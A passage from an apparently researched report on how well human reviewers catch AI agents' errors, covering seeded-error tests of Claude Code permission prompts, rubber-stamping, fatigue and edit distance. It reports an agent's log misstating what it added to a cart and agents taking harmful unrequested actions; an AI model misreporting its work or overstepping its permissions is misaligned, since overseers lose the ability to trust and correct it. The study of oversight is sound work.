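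Seeded errors avoid this problem. Researchers plant known mistakes among the proposals and record whether reviewers reject or correct them. Because the researchers know how many they planted, they also know how many got through. If reviewers stop 40 out of 100 seeded errors, their catch rate for those errors is 40%, give or take about ten percentage points for chance.

### One dangerous command per session

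Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Claude Code normally asks the user's permission before it runs a command. Partway through each session, one of these prompts showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it was about.

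Of the 1,053 testers, 910 approved the dangerous command and 143 rejected it, a catch rate of 13.6%. The sampling error is about two percentage points either way. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the rate doesn't show whether about one in seven testers reads every prompt or every tester reads about one in seven prompts.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published no counts for either group. If the later group had 100 testers, 5% would be five people, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%. The drop is still probably too large to be due to chance. But the two groups were made up of different people, and testers who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach their fiftieth.

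In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone can't confirm this. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 prompts propose something dangerous and that users reject 13.6% of these. They would approve about 86 dangerous prompts, and the log would contain 3,000 rejections in total. If they rejected all 100, the log would contain about 3,086 rejections, and the approval rate would still round to 97%.

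Anthropic's earlier post reported an approval rate of 93%, so rejections have fallen from 7% of prompts to 3%. One of several possible causes is that users may now see different prompts, because by June 2026 about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans than at single commands, which is plausible. But people may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want, or because rejecting it is the quickest way to ask for a different approach. We can't convert the 39% into a catch rate without knowing how many of the plans were wrong.

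The experiment's limits may bias the result in different directions. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files or customers of their own to protect. Somebody working on a real project would have more reason to read the command and would know better what it could destroy. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

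Anthropic was also arguing for an alternative. In the same post, it announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts by default, and reported that the check blocked 89% of the same commands. This doesn't make the human figure wrong, but Anthropic chose the commands, the setting and the comparison. Commenting independently, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe, though this is an informed opinion and not a repetition of the experiment.

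Anthropic also didn't publish how often the testers rejected harmless commands. A tester who rejected one prompt in seven at random would have scored about as well as the group. The 3% rejection rate in ordinary use suggests that people aren't rejecting at random, but that rate comes from different people doing different work.

### Editing a draft and leaving the error in

Physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught a larger share of the errors but still missed most of them. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with a drafted reply that the physicians could edit before "sending" it. The physicians came from 13 clinical sites, according to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMED Project's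 summary of the study for clinicians.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists errors in four of the drafts. One misspelt a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

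At least 13 of the 20 physicians failed to correct each error, and 15 failed to correct the one about the child. On average a physician missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. But between 35% and 45% sent a given erroneous draft without any edit, which is 7 to 9 of the 20. The rest of those who missed the error must have changed something else. For each erroneous draft, the 20 decisions therefore divide roughly as follows:

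| What the physicians did | Number out of 20 | Entry in an approval log |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the draft unchanged | 7 to 9 | Approved |
| Edited the draft but left the error in | 4 to 8 | Edited |
| Edited the draft and corrected the error | 5 to 7 | Edited |

The middle row is a subtraction from the published ranges and not a count that either summary reports.

Counting every edit as a caught error can overstate how many errors reviewers catch, because a reviewer can edit a draft without checking its facts. By that count, the physicians caught 11 to 13 of 20 errors, or 55% to 65%, when they actually caught 25% to 35%. Similarly, if the refund policy allowed only $40 and the reviewer rewrites the apology but leaves the amount at $60, the log records an edit even though the customer still receives the wrong amount.

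The study had only 20 physicians, so its miss rate of 13 in 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%. Its four errors also can't represent everything an AI system gets wrong in a medical message, and the patients were invented, so missed errors couldn't have harmed anyone. Still, the physicians had the relevant training, and afterwards 90% of them called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

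### Catches and false alarms from the same reviewers

*EduPanel*, the source of the rates in the refund example, measured how often the same reviewers caught errors and how often they raised false alarms. Twelve experts with teaching experience reviewed an AI system's scores for 12 teaching videos. The system scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The researchers replaced some scores with false ones at least two points from the original. They told the experts that the system could be wrong, but not that they had altered any scores.

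The experts rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an objection. The 44% catch rate is based on 26 planted errors, and the 10% false-alarm rate is based on 80 correct scores. The experts caught excessive praise more often (51%) than excessive criticism (40%).

Each of the 12 experts judged every score, which makes 312 judgements of planted errors and 960 of correct scores. The experts objected to about 137 of the planted errors and 96 of the correct scores, so 59% of these objections were right. But about a quarter of the scores in this comparison were errors. At the refund desk, where only 5% of drafts are wrong, the same rates gave a precision of 19%. If 1% were wrong, it would be about 4%. Precision falls because errors are rarer, even though the reviewers are equally skilled in all three cases. An experiment with many planted errors will therefore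 make rejections look more trustworthy than they are in a log where errors are rare.

The 10% false-alarm rate may be somewhat too high for ordinary approval work. *EduPanel* treats an AI score as correct if it is within one point of the reference score, which a single researcher settled after seeing the experts' ratings and the AI's comments. An expert who objected to a one-point difference would therefore count as raising a false alarm, even if the objection was reasonable. If the true rate were 5%, precision at a 5% error rate would be 32%, so about two thirds of the objections would still be to good work.

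### Errors that reviewers cannot see

An error goes unnoticed when the evidence is on the screen but the reviewer overlooks it or fails to understand it. For example, a reviewer might miss a $600 refund for a $60 parcel. An error is invisible when what the reviewer sees contains no sign of it. A refund would be an invisible error if the carrier's records showed that the parcel arrived on time, but the reviewer saw only the customer's complaint and the agent's draft.

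Testers in Anthropic's experiment probably just didn't notice most of the errors they missed, since the dangerous command was in the prompt and the automated check blocked 800 of the commands they had approved. The physicians' misses were more mixed. They could have recognised the signs of a blood clot in the exchange, but the outdated vaccination advice would look correct to anybody who didn't know that the guidance had changed.

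Agents can make errors hard to see by misreporting their own work. In the Magentic-UI study described earlier, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to have the agent order a pizza, and one participant also ordered garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Omissions are also hard to see, because a list of the agent's steps doesn't include the ones it skipped. When the agent failed to find all the tuna appetizers, it usually hadn't scrolled down to the relevant part of the page.

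*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes from problems like these that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone and need to supervise it while it works. But showing reviewers more of the process isn't enough by itself. In a second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants could open the agent's full record of its actions, and several accepted wrong answers because the steps looked reasonable.

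Many errors fall between the two kinds, because a reviewer can find them only by running a test or looking something up. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors with 36 people who knew some Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed all the automatic checks. Participants had been warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

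One task was to add up a club member's charges, and the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task might not expose this defect. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should then be zero. A participant could also find the defect by reading the code.

The participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. The other 43 attempts failed at different points:

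- In 6, the participant ran only the compulsory automatic checks.
- In 23, the participant made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code.
- In 5, the participant tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the actual one.
- In 5, the participant produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.
- In 4, the participant recognised the defect but didn't manage to repair it.

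In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced a result that showed the defect. In only five did the participant overlook such a result. Telling these reviewers which requirements the automatic checks had not covered would probably have helped more than telling them to pay more attention.

In 79% of the failed attempts with a confidence rating, participants said they were confident that the code met every requirement, giving a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers how sure they were would therefore not have identified the misses.

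More careful review can raise the catch rate only so far, because some errors can't be seen on the review screen. Suppose 20 of the shop's 50 errors are of this kind, and reviewers catch 20 of the other 30. Their catch rate is 40%, as before. If they caught 90% of the visible errors, they would stop 27 of the 50, or 54%. They couldn't exceed 60% unless the shop added the missing information, such as the carrier's records, to the screen.

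Now suppose the shop measures its catch rate using only visible seeded errors and gets 67%. A second review finds that 20 of the month's rejections were true errors, so the shop divides 20 by 0.67 and concludes the agent made 30 errors, of which 10 got through. In fact the agent made 50, and 30 got through. The 67% rate was accurate for the seeded errors, but those were easier to catch than the agent's own.

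### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

A catch rate depends heavily on which errors researchers plant. Dissanayake and colleagues meant their hidden defects to be comparable, and pilot sessions showed no large differences between them. In the study itself, however, participants fixed 75% of the defects in the task about charges and 8% in another. If the researchers had used only one of these two tasks, they would have reported a very different catch rate for the same people.

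Researchers have good reason to plant obvious errors, because they need to be certain that the item is wrong and that a reviewer could tell. *EduPanel* started with 34 altered scores and dropped eight because the experts had no clear consensus or because finding the error required knowledge from outside the video. Experts caught more of the remaining errors when they were larger, finding 29% of the scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off.

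Natural errors aren't screened this way. One of the videos, on cell division, placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they rated it without seeing the AI's comments. One expert remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. This mistake was in the video, not in the AI's scores, but the screening removed errors of this kind from the test.

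Claude Code's real mistakes also look less alarming than a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's earlier post gives examples adapted from its incident log. One user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another asked it to cancel "my job", and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Each command would be harmless in other circumstances, so a reviewer can recognise the mistake only by knowing what the user meant or who owns the job. The catch rate for errors like these could be below 13.6%, but it could also be higher, because the person who gave the instruction knows what they meant and has their own work at stake.

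Planted errors can also be harder to catch than natural ones. Dissanayake and colleagues chose their hidden defects because the automatic checks missed them, but an agent's natural bugs include many that make a test fail. Their participants readily found defects that made a test fail. A catch rate based only on hidden defects would therefore underestimate the share of all the agent's errors that reviewers catch.

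Reviewers may also behave differently once they suspect a test. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their code had actually performed. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. One said the results had made them suspect a trap, though practice may account for part of the rise. Reviewers in ordinary jobs rarely learn what they missed, so they more closely resemble the participants before the feedback.

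Evidence on natural errors is scarce. Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. This suggests that harmful actions get past people in real use. The 6.3% isn't a miss rate, though, because it leaves out the harmful actions that users stopped, and some of the actions it counts may have run under a standing rule without prompting the user.

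Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues come closest to measuring a natural catch rate, using actual answers from Magentic-UI. In their second study, 12 people judged whether each answer was correct. They caught 39%, 52% or 65% of the wrong answers, depending on how the interface summarised the agent's work, but each summary came with different tasks, which could explain the differences. The third study balanced the tasks, and half the answers were wrong. Its reported accuracies and confidence scores imply that 12 new participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with both the ordinary display and an improved one. They rejected 2 of 48 correct answers.

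That is a catch rate of 54%, four times the figure for Anthropic's testers, but it doesn't follow that natural errors are easier to catch. These participants had to answer the question "Is this result correct?", had about five minutes for it, and could use the browser to do the task again themselves. Differences of this kind separate all the experiments:

| Reviewers | Errors | What counted as a catch | Catch rate |
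|---|---|---|---|
| 1,053 paid testers | One planted dangerous command each | Rejecting the command | 13.6% |
| 20 physicians | 4 planted errors in 18 drafts | Correcting the error before sending | About 33% |
| 36 people with some Python | Planted defects that passed the checks | Repairing the code | 39% |
| 12 experts | 26 planted false scores | Rating agreement at 1 or 2 out of 5 | 44% |
| 12 employees of a technology firm | Natural wrong answers | Answering "No" when asked if it was correct | 54% |

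The conditions in the last row are the least like those behind an approval log, where people review proposals in the middle of other work and nobody asks them to look for an error. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes the research field because most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, and few examine how people supervise AI systems in real settings.

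A direct test would show the same reviewers planted and natural errors under the same conditions and compare how often they caught each kind. *EduPanel* came close, because its 12 experts rated their agreement with the planted errors and also with six scores that the AI system itself had gotten wrong by more than one point. The researchers left those six out of the comparison because they belonged neither with the planted errors nor with the correct scores. They have released the ratings, so anyone could calculate how often the experts objected to the system's own mistakes, although six scores would give only a rough answer.

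## How do rubber-stamping and fatigue change the labels?

Reviewers at work sometimes rubber-stamp a proposal, approving it without examining it, whereas people in an experiment usually look at what they have to judge. A reviewer who hasn't read a proposal can neither catch an error in it nor raise a false alarm about it, so rubber-stamping lowers both s and f.

Suppose reviewers examine only a share λ of the proposals, chosen without regard to which ones contain errors, and approve the rest unread. Among the proposals they examine, they reject a share s₀ of the errors and a share f₀ of the sound work. The rejection rate is then

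r = λ(πs₀ + (1 − π)f₀).

The precision of rejections is λπs₀ divided by this sum. λ is a factor of both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and precision is the same as if reviewers had examined everything.

Suppose the refund desk's agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 drafts, and reviewers reject 40% of the errors they examine (s₀) and 2% of the sound drafts (f₀). If they examine every draft, they reject 20 errors and 19 sound drafts, or 39 in all. If they examine only 25%, they reject 5 errors and 4.75 sound drafts, or about 10 in all. The overall catch rate falls from 40% to 10%, and 45 errors reach customers instead of 30. Rechecking the rejected drafts would not reveal this decline, because precision is still 51%. A manager who counted rejections as errors would wrongly conclude that the agent was making a quarter as many errors as before.

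A very low rejection rate can be a sign of rubber-stamping. If attentive reviewers reject 2% of sound drafts (false alarms), even a perfect agent would get 20 rejections in 1,000, so a better agent can't be the whole explanation for a month with 10. But the team can only make this argument if it has measured the false-alarm rate, and that rate can also fall because reviewers have learned the policy.

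The formula assumes that reviewers choose drafts to read at random. An experienced reviewer may instead glance at every draft and study only those that look odd. Suppose the 250 drafts she studies include 30 of the 50 errors. At the same rejection rates, she rejects 12 errors and 4.4 sound drafts, which raises precision to 73%, and 38 errors get through. She does better than the rubber-stamper, who skips just as many drafts, because she chooses which ones to skip.

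Sometimes nobody reviews the proposal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. Some reports involved both. Because these counts cover only reported trouble, they don't show how often automatic approval works out well. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. If a log records such actions as approved, λ is zero for that part of the log.

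### Repeated prompts

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they see repeatedly. Hospitals and clinics have studied it for years because their software interrupts doctors with alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York who received almost 1.3 million reminders about matters such as vaccinations and screening tests.

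One study tested two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. They might respond less to an alert the longer it has been in use, or they might be overloaded by many alerts at once, many of them uninformative. The records fit the second explanation better. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one, so a clinician who accepted 20% would be expected to accept 14% after one more was added. For each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient, acceptance fell by 10%. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

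Time alone had little visible effect. Of six newly introduced reminders, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak and then a decline, probably because more and more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

These results come from comparing clinicians, not from an experiment, and nobody checked which dismissals were mistakes. Dismissing a repeated reminder is sometimes correct, since a patient who had a good reason to refuse a test in March may still have that reason in June.

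Approving is usually the quickest way past an agent's prompt, so habituation looks like agreement, whereas in a clinic it looks like disagreement with the software because the quickest way past a reminder is to dismiss it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

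Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's bank transactions. One group of 34 people decided on every action, and approved about 40% of the unrequested actions and 94% of the required ones. Another group of 35 first set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They mostly chose "ask" and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

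The second group's prompts were a selected sample, because people saw no prompts for actions they had already ruled out. But the group's overall block rate for unrequested actions was also about 20 percentage points lower, even counting automatic blocks. An 18-action session is too short to reveal much about habituation over weeks, but the result shows that the number of prompts isn't the only thing that determines how readily people approve.

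### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. The classic demonstration is *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). People searching artificial baggage images missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of the images contained one as when 50% did, according to the summary of that result in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Other researchers have since found the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

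How often each kind of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game where players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If errors of all kinds affected 5% of the shop's refunds, but payments to the wrong account affected only one in 2,000, reviewers could be reasonably good at catching errors in general and still miss most of those payments.

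Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why this happens. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell targets from non-targets from how much evidence they require before reporting a target. When targets became rare, people's ability to tell them apart did not reliably change, but they required much more evidence, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Requiring more evidence makes people miss more targets, which lowers s, and usually raise fewer false alarms, which lowers f.

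Inattention may also contribute. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) draws the conclusion in its title from a comparison of targets in 10% and 50% of images, with 60 participants. In a log, a reviewer who demands stronger evidence will make fewer rejections, but a larger share of them will be correct. A reviewer who approves actions while their mind wanders will behave more like the rubber-stamper in the formula.

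It is unclear how strongly the prevalence effect applies to approval work. Most of these experiments had people search pictures, and the effect was larger when participants were told after each picture whether they had been right. Refund reviewers are seldom told. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the opposite happens, and people widen their definition of a category as it becomes rarer. A reviewer who no longer sees outrageous refunds might start rejecting $55 refunds they would once have approved, so false alarms would rise as the agent made fewer errors. Caruso and colleagues also found signs that small studies with large effects were more likely to be published, and they could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

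Even so, the effect is a reason to be cautious about the catch rates in the previous section, because errors were far more common in most of those experiments than at the refund desk. A catch rate measured where errors are common is probably too high for a log where they are rare. A team that plants many errors among its own proposals could inflate its measured catch rate in the same way.

### Deferring to the agent

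Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. To measure it cleanly, researchers would ask two comparable groups of people to judge the same cases, one group with the suggestion and one without. An approval log contains only judgments made with the suggestion, so it lacks the second group.

The study by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some idea of how trust in a coding agent changes from task to task. In interviews before the experiment, one regular user of AI tools said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In the experiment, the agent sometimes failed visibly, with a comment that pointed out the fault. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it was in the task right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between.

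If this result holds up, a single success can undo the caution that a failure produces. But the result is based on 11 attempts by six people. The tasks also differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after adjusting for this. Across all hidden defects, the share fixed was almost the same before the visible failure (39%) as after it (40%).

The effect of automation bias on the log depends on when reviewers defer. If they defer regardless of the draft's content, the effect is the same as examining a smaller share λ. But they may defer mainly when a draft looks plausible. In the earlier example, reviewers caught 18 of 30 blatant errors and 2 of 20 subtle ones. If they began to trust every plausible draft, they might still catch the 18 blatant errors but miss all the subtle ones. Rejections would fall from 39 to 37, which would be easy to overlook, while the catch rate for subtle errors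 would fall from 10% to zero.

### Tired reviewers

The most famous evidence on fatigue comes from Israeli parole boards. The share of favourable rulings started at about 65%, dropped to nearly zero during each session, and returned to about 65% after a food break. Professor Levav, one of the researchers, interprets this in Columbia Business School's *how extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* to mean that judges increasingly tend to leave things as they are when they make one ruling after another. The study couldn't separate the effects of food and rest.

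Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, objected that this interpretation holds only if the order of cases is unrelated to the timing of the breaks. If boards heard weaker applications, such as those from prisoners without a lawyer, towards the end of a session, approvals would fall even if the judges were fully alert. The near-zero figure is also less dramatic than it sounds, because sessions varied in length and the latest points rest on few cases. National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch* reports that on most days approvals did not quite reach zero. Economists who later studied early-release decisions found a similar but weaker pattern. Some effect of this kind may well exist, but the original figures are a poor guide to its size.

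The parole data also don't record which rulings were right, so they can't show that tired judges made more mistakes. Fatigue may push refund reviewers the other way, because a parole board leaves things as they are by refusing, whereas the easy answer at many refund desks is to approve. The criticism about case order applies to refunds too. If the agent sends its most complicated refunds at the end of the day, late decisions will differ from early ones for reasons unrelated to fatigue. The shop could check this by putting the drafts in random order.

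A tired reviewer might also stop comparing amounts with orders but continue to reject drafts for an awkward tone. The catch rate would then fall while the false-alarm rate stayed at 2%. If the catch rate fell as it did in Anthropic's test, from 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts, reviewers would catch 8.5 of the 50 errors at first and 2.5 later, but they would reject 19 sound drafts in both cases. The rejection rate would fall only from 2.75% to 2.15%. Chance could easily produce that difference of six rejections per 1,000 drafts between two months. Meanwhile, the number of errors that get through would rise from 41.5 to 47.5, and precision would drop from 31% to 12%.

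The same loss of vigilance can therefore look very different in the log. In the last three rows below, reviewers catch 10% of the errors and let 45 through:

| Reviewers' behaviour | False-alarm rate f | Errors rejected | Sound drafts rejected | All rejections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | 2% | 20 | 19 | 39 | 51% |
| Catch fewer errors, raise as many false alarms | 2% | 5 | 19 | 24 | 21% |
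| Examine a random quarter of the drafts | 0.5% | 5 | 4.75 | 9.75 | 51% |
| Demand stronger evidence before rejecting | 0.1% | 5 | 0.98 | 5.98 | 84% |

The last row uses the standard version of signal detection theory, in which the evidence of an error follows two bell curves of equal width, one for good drafts and one for bad. This assumes reviewers can tell good drafts from bad ones as well as before. Their rejections look very accurate, but they miss nine errors in ten.

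### When the agent improves

A better agent makes fewer errors, and reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when they are rare. Suppose a new version makes 10 errors in 1,000 refunds instead of 50, and reviewers catch 20% of the errors and reject 1% of the sound drafts. They would reject about 12 drafts, 2 with errors and about 10 without. The old agent would produce almost the same number of rejections if reviewers examined only 30% of its drafts, but 44 errors would reach customers instead of 8.

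The improvement is real in the first case, even though the reviewers have become worse. At a catch rate of 40%, 30 of the old agent's 50 errors reached customers, so a version that makes fewer than 30 errors is better for customers even if reviewers catch none of them. When reviewers are very good, a better agent can lead to more errors reaching customers. If reviewers catch 90% of 50 errors, 5 get through, but if the agent then makes only 20 errors and the catch rate falls to 60%, 8 get through.

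It is unclear how far the catch rate would actually fall. The experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined compare rare targets with targets that appear in roughly half the images, and in most of the rare conditions targets appeared in 2% to 5% of images. A drop from 5% to 1% is a much smaller absolute change than a drop from about 50% to 5%. The data from the game suggest that detection keeps getting worse at very low frequencies, but players searching for illegal items have a different task from reviewers who expect most work to be fine.

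Training may also make rubber-stamping worse. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that if developers train or select agents by approval, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely. They present this as a possible failure and don't measure it.

### Do quick decisions show that nobody is reading?

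The number of rejections can't establish whether reviewers are rubber-stamping, so teams look for other signs. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that drop while approval rates stay constant, review times that don't rise with the complexity of the agent's work, and disagreement that declines over time.

Decision time carries some information about whether a reviewer caught a defect. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it. But participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing in successful attempts (62% compared with 43%), which suggests that they were reading or thinking. Eye movement, heart and breathing data did not reliably separate catches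 from misses.

Quick reviews can still be useful. In Yan's experiment, the people who decided on all 18 actions took about 142 seconds, or 8 seconds per action, and blocked 60% of the unrequested ones. A third group, who saw only the ten actions that an automated check had flagged, took about 12 seconds per action and blocked 54%. The two groups saw different mixes of actions, so this doesn't show that taking longer is useless, but no sensible time cut-off would have identified the better reviewers.

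Review time is an ambiguous sign of how carefully someone checked. A refund reviewer may need only three seconds to see that an amount matches an order, and a programmer who has watched the agent work may have decided before the prompt appears. A draft can also sit open while the reviewer is at lunch. It is more informative to compare the same person across tasks. In the programming experiment, 16 participants fixed one hidden defect and missed another, and on average they rated their checking 0.9 points higher on a five-point scale for the task where they succeeded. People who generally rated their checking higher did not check more than others.

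A rejection rate near zero is just as hard to interpret. Suppose an excellent agent makes one error in 1,000 refunds, and its reviewers catch 90% of errors and reject 0.1% of sound drafts. They will reject about two of the 1,000 drafts. If reviewers examine only 5% of the original agent's 1,000 drafts, they will also reject about two. On average, 0.1 errors get through in the first case and 49 in the second.

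Review times that don't vary with difficulty suggest rubber-stamping only if harder proposals take longer to check, and often they don't. For example, an agent may consult six systems to calculate a refund, while the reviewer only has to compare the final amount with a limit. Times may also rise with complexity even when nobody reviews carefully, because people have to scroll through more text to reach the button at the bottom.

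When reviewers disagree with the agent less over time, they may have given up, the agent may have improved, or the reviewers may have learned the refund policy and so raise fewer false alarms.

All these measures also lose value once people know their employer uses them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may adapt to the measure. If the shop required ten seconds per draft, reviewers could wait ten seconds before clicking. It is harder to pass a planted-error test by waiting, because the reviewer has to find the error.

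## What does the size of an edit measure?

A reviewer who corrects a draft leaves more evidence than one who only approves or rejects it, because the log can keep both the draft and the final text. Teams often compare the two by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final text. They treat a high edit distance as a sign of a bad draft. Edit distance can be measured in characters or, as here, in words.

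Suppose the shop's agent drafts "The refund has been issued to your card." The reviewer sees that the payment failed and inserts "not" after "has". To find the edit distance, a program works through both sentences from the start. Write D(i, j) for the smallest number of edits that turns the first i words of the draft into the first j words of the final text. The last step must be a deletion, an insertion or a pairing of two words, so D(i, j) is the smallest of three numbers:

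- D(i − 1, j) + 1, if the program deletes word i of the draft;
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, if it inserts word j of the final text;
- D(i − 1, j − 1) if the two words match, or one more than that if it has to substitute one for the other.

Here "The refund has" and the other five words match, so inserting "not" is the only edit and the distance is 1. Long drafts tend to need more edits than short ones, so teams usually divide the distance by the number of words in the draft. This draft has eight words, so the normalised distance is 1/8 = 0.125.

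On another day the payment does go through, but a colleague finds the same draft stiff and sends "We've sent the money back to your card" instead. The last three words match and the program substitutes the other five, so the distance is 5 and the normalised distance is 5/8 = 0.625. Both versions tell the customer the same thing. Judged by edit distance, this accurate draft is five times worse than the one with a false statement about the customer's money.

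Normalising can make this worse. If the missing "not" belonged in an 80-word message, the score would be 0.0125. Changing $60 to $600 also counts as one edit, the same as changing it to $61.

### Learning from users' edits

Some researchers assume that edit distance measures how bad a draft was. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that users edit a response because it is deficient, and that the more they have to edit, the more deficient it was. They treat the amount of editing as a penalty, which is zero for an unedited response, and use it to train a language model. They also train the model to imitate the final text and to prefer that text to its own draft.

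The assumption is reasonable for their purpose, which is to fit a model to what its users want, so style counts as much as substance. If a user always shortens the model's emails, a long email is deficient for that user even if every sentence in it is true. The researchers test their methods in two domains adapted from earlier work by Gao and colleagues, where a simulated user has hidden preferences that the model must infer from edits alone.

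An approval log differs from this setting in several ways. Misra and colleagues expect edits to be of decent quality because users are solving their own problems, but a refund reviewer is solving a customer's. Their theory also requires users to be more likely to change a worse text into a better one than the reverse, in proportion to how much better it is. A reviewer who wrongly believes that the limit is $50 will keep changing correct $60 refunds to $50 and will never make the opposite change. Misra and colleagues allow for users who only partly repair a response, so they don't rely on imitating the final text alone. But a partial repair has a smaller edit distance than a full one, so a bad draft gets a smaller penalty when the user gives up early.

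### Distance from what?

The size of an edit is the distance between the draft and whatever the reviewer sent. It equals the draft's error only if the reviewer's version is right. Sales forecasts illustrate the difference well because the true figure arrives later. Suppose a shop's software forecasts 100 orders for next week and a planner raises the forecast to 130, an edit of 30. That same edit reduces the error from 40 to 10 if 140 orders come in, but increases it from 5 to 25 if 105 come in.

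The size of the edit puts bounds on the software's error only when the error remaining after the edit is also known. The software's error must lie between the difference of these two numbers and their sum. With 140 orders it lies between 30 − 10 = 20 and 30 + 10 = 40, and with 105 orders between 5 and 55. If the planner changes nothing, the edit is zero and the remaining error equals the software's error, so the edit provides no information about it.

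A message can also be correct in many different wordings, so the relevant distance is from the draft to the nearest correct version. When the payment had gone through, the draft "The refund has been issued to your card" was already correct, so that distance was zero even though the colleague changed five words.

### Minimal repairs in machine translation

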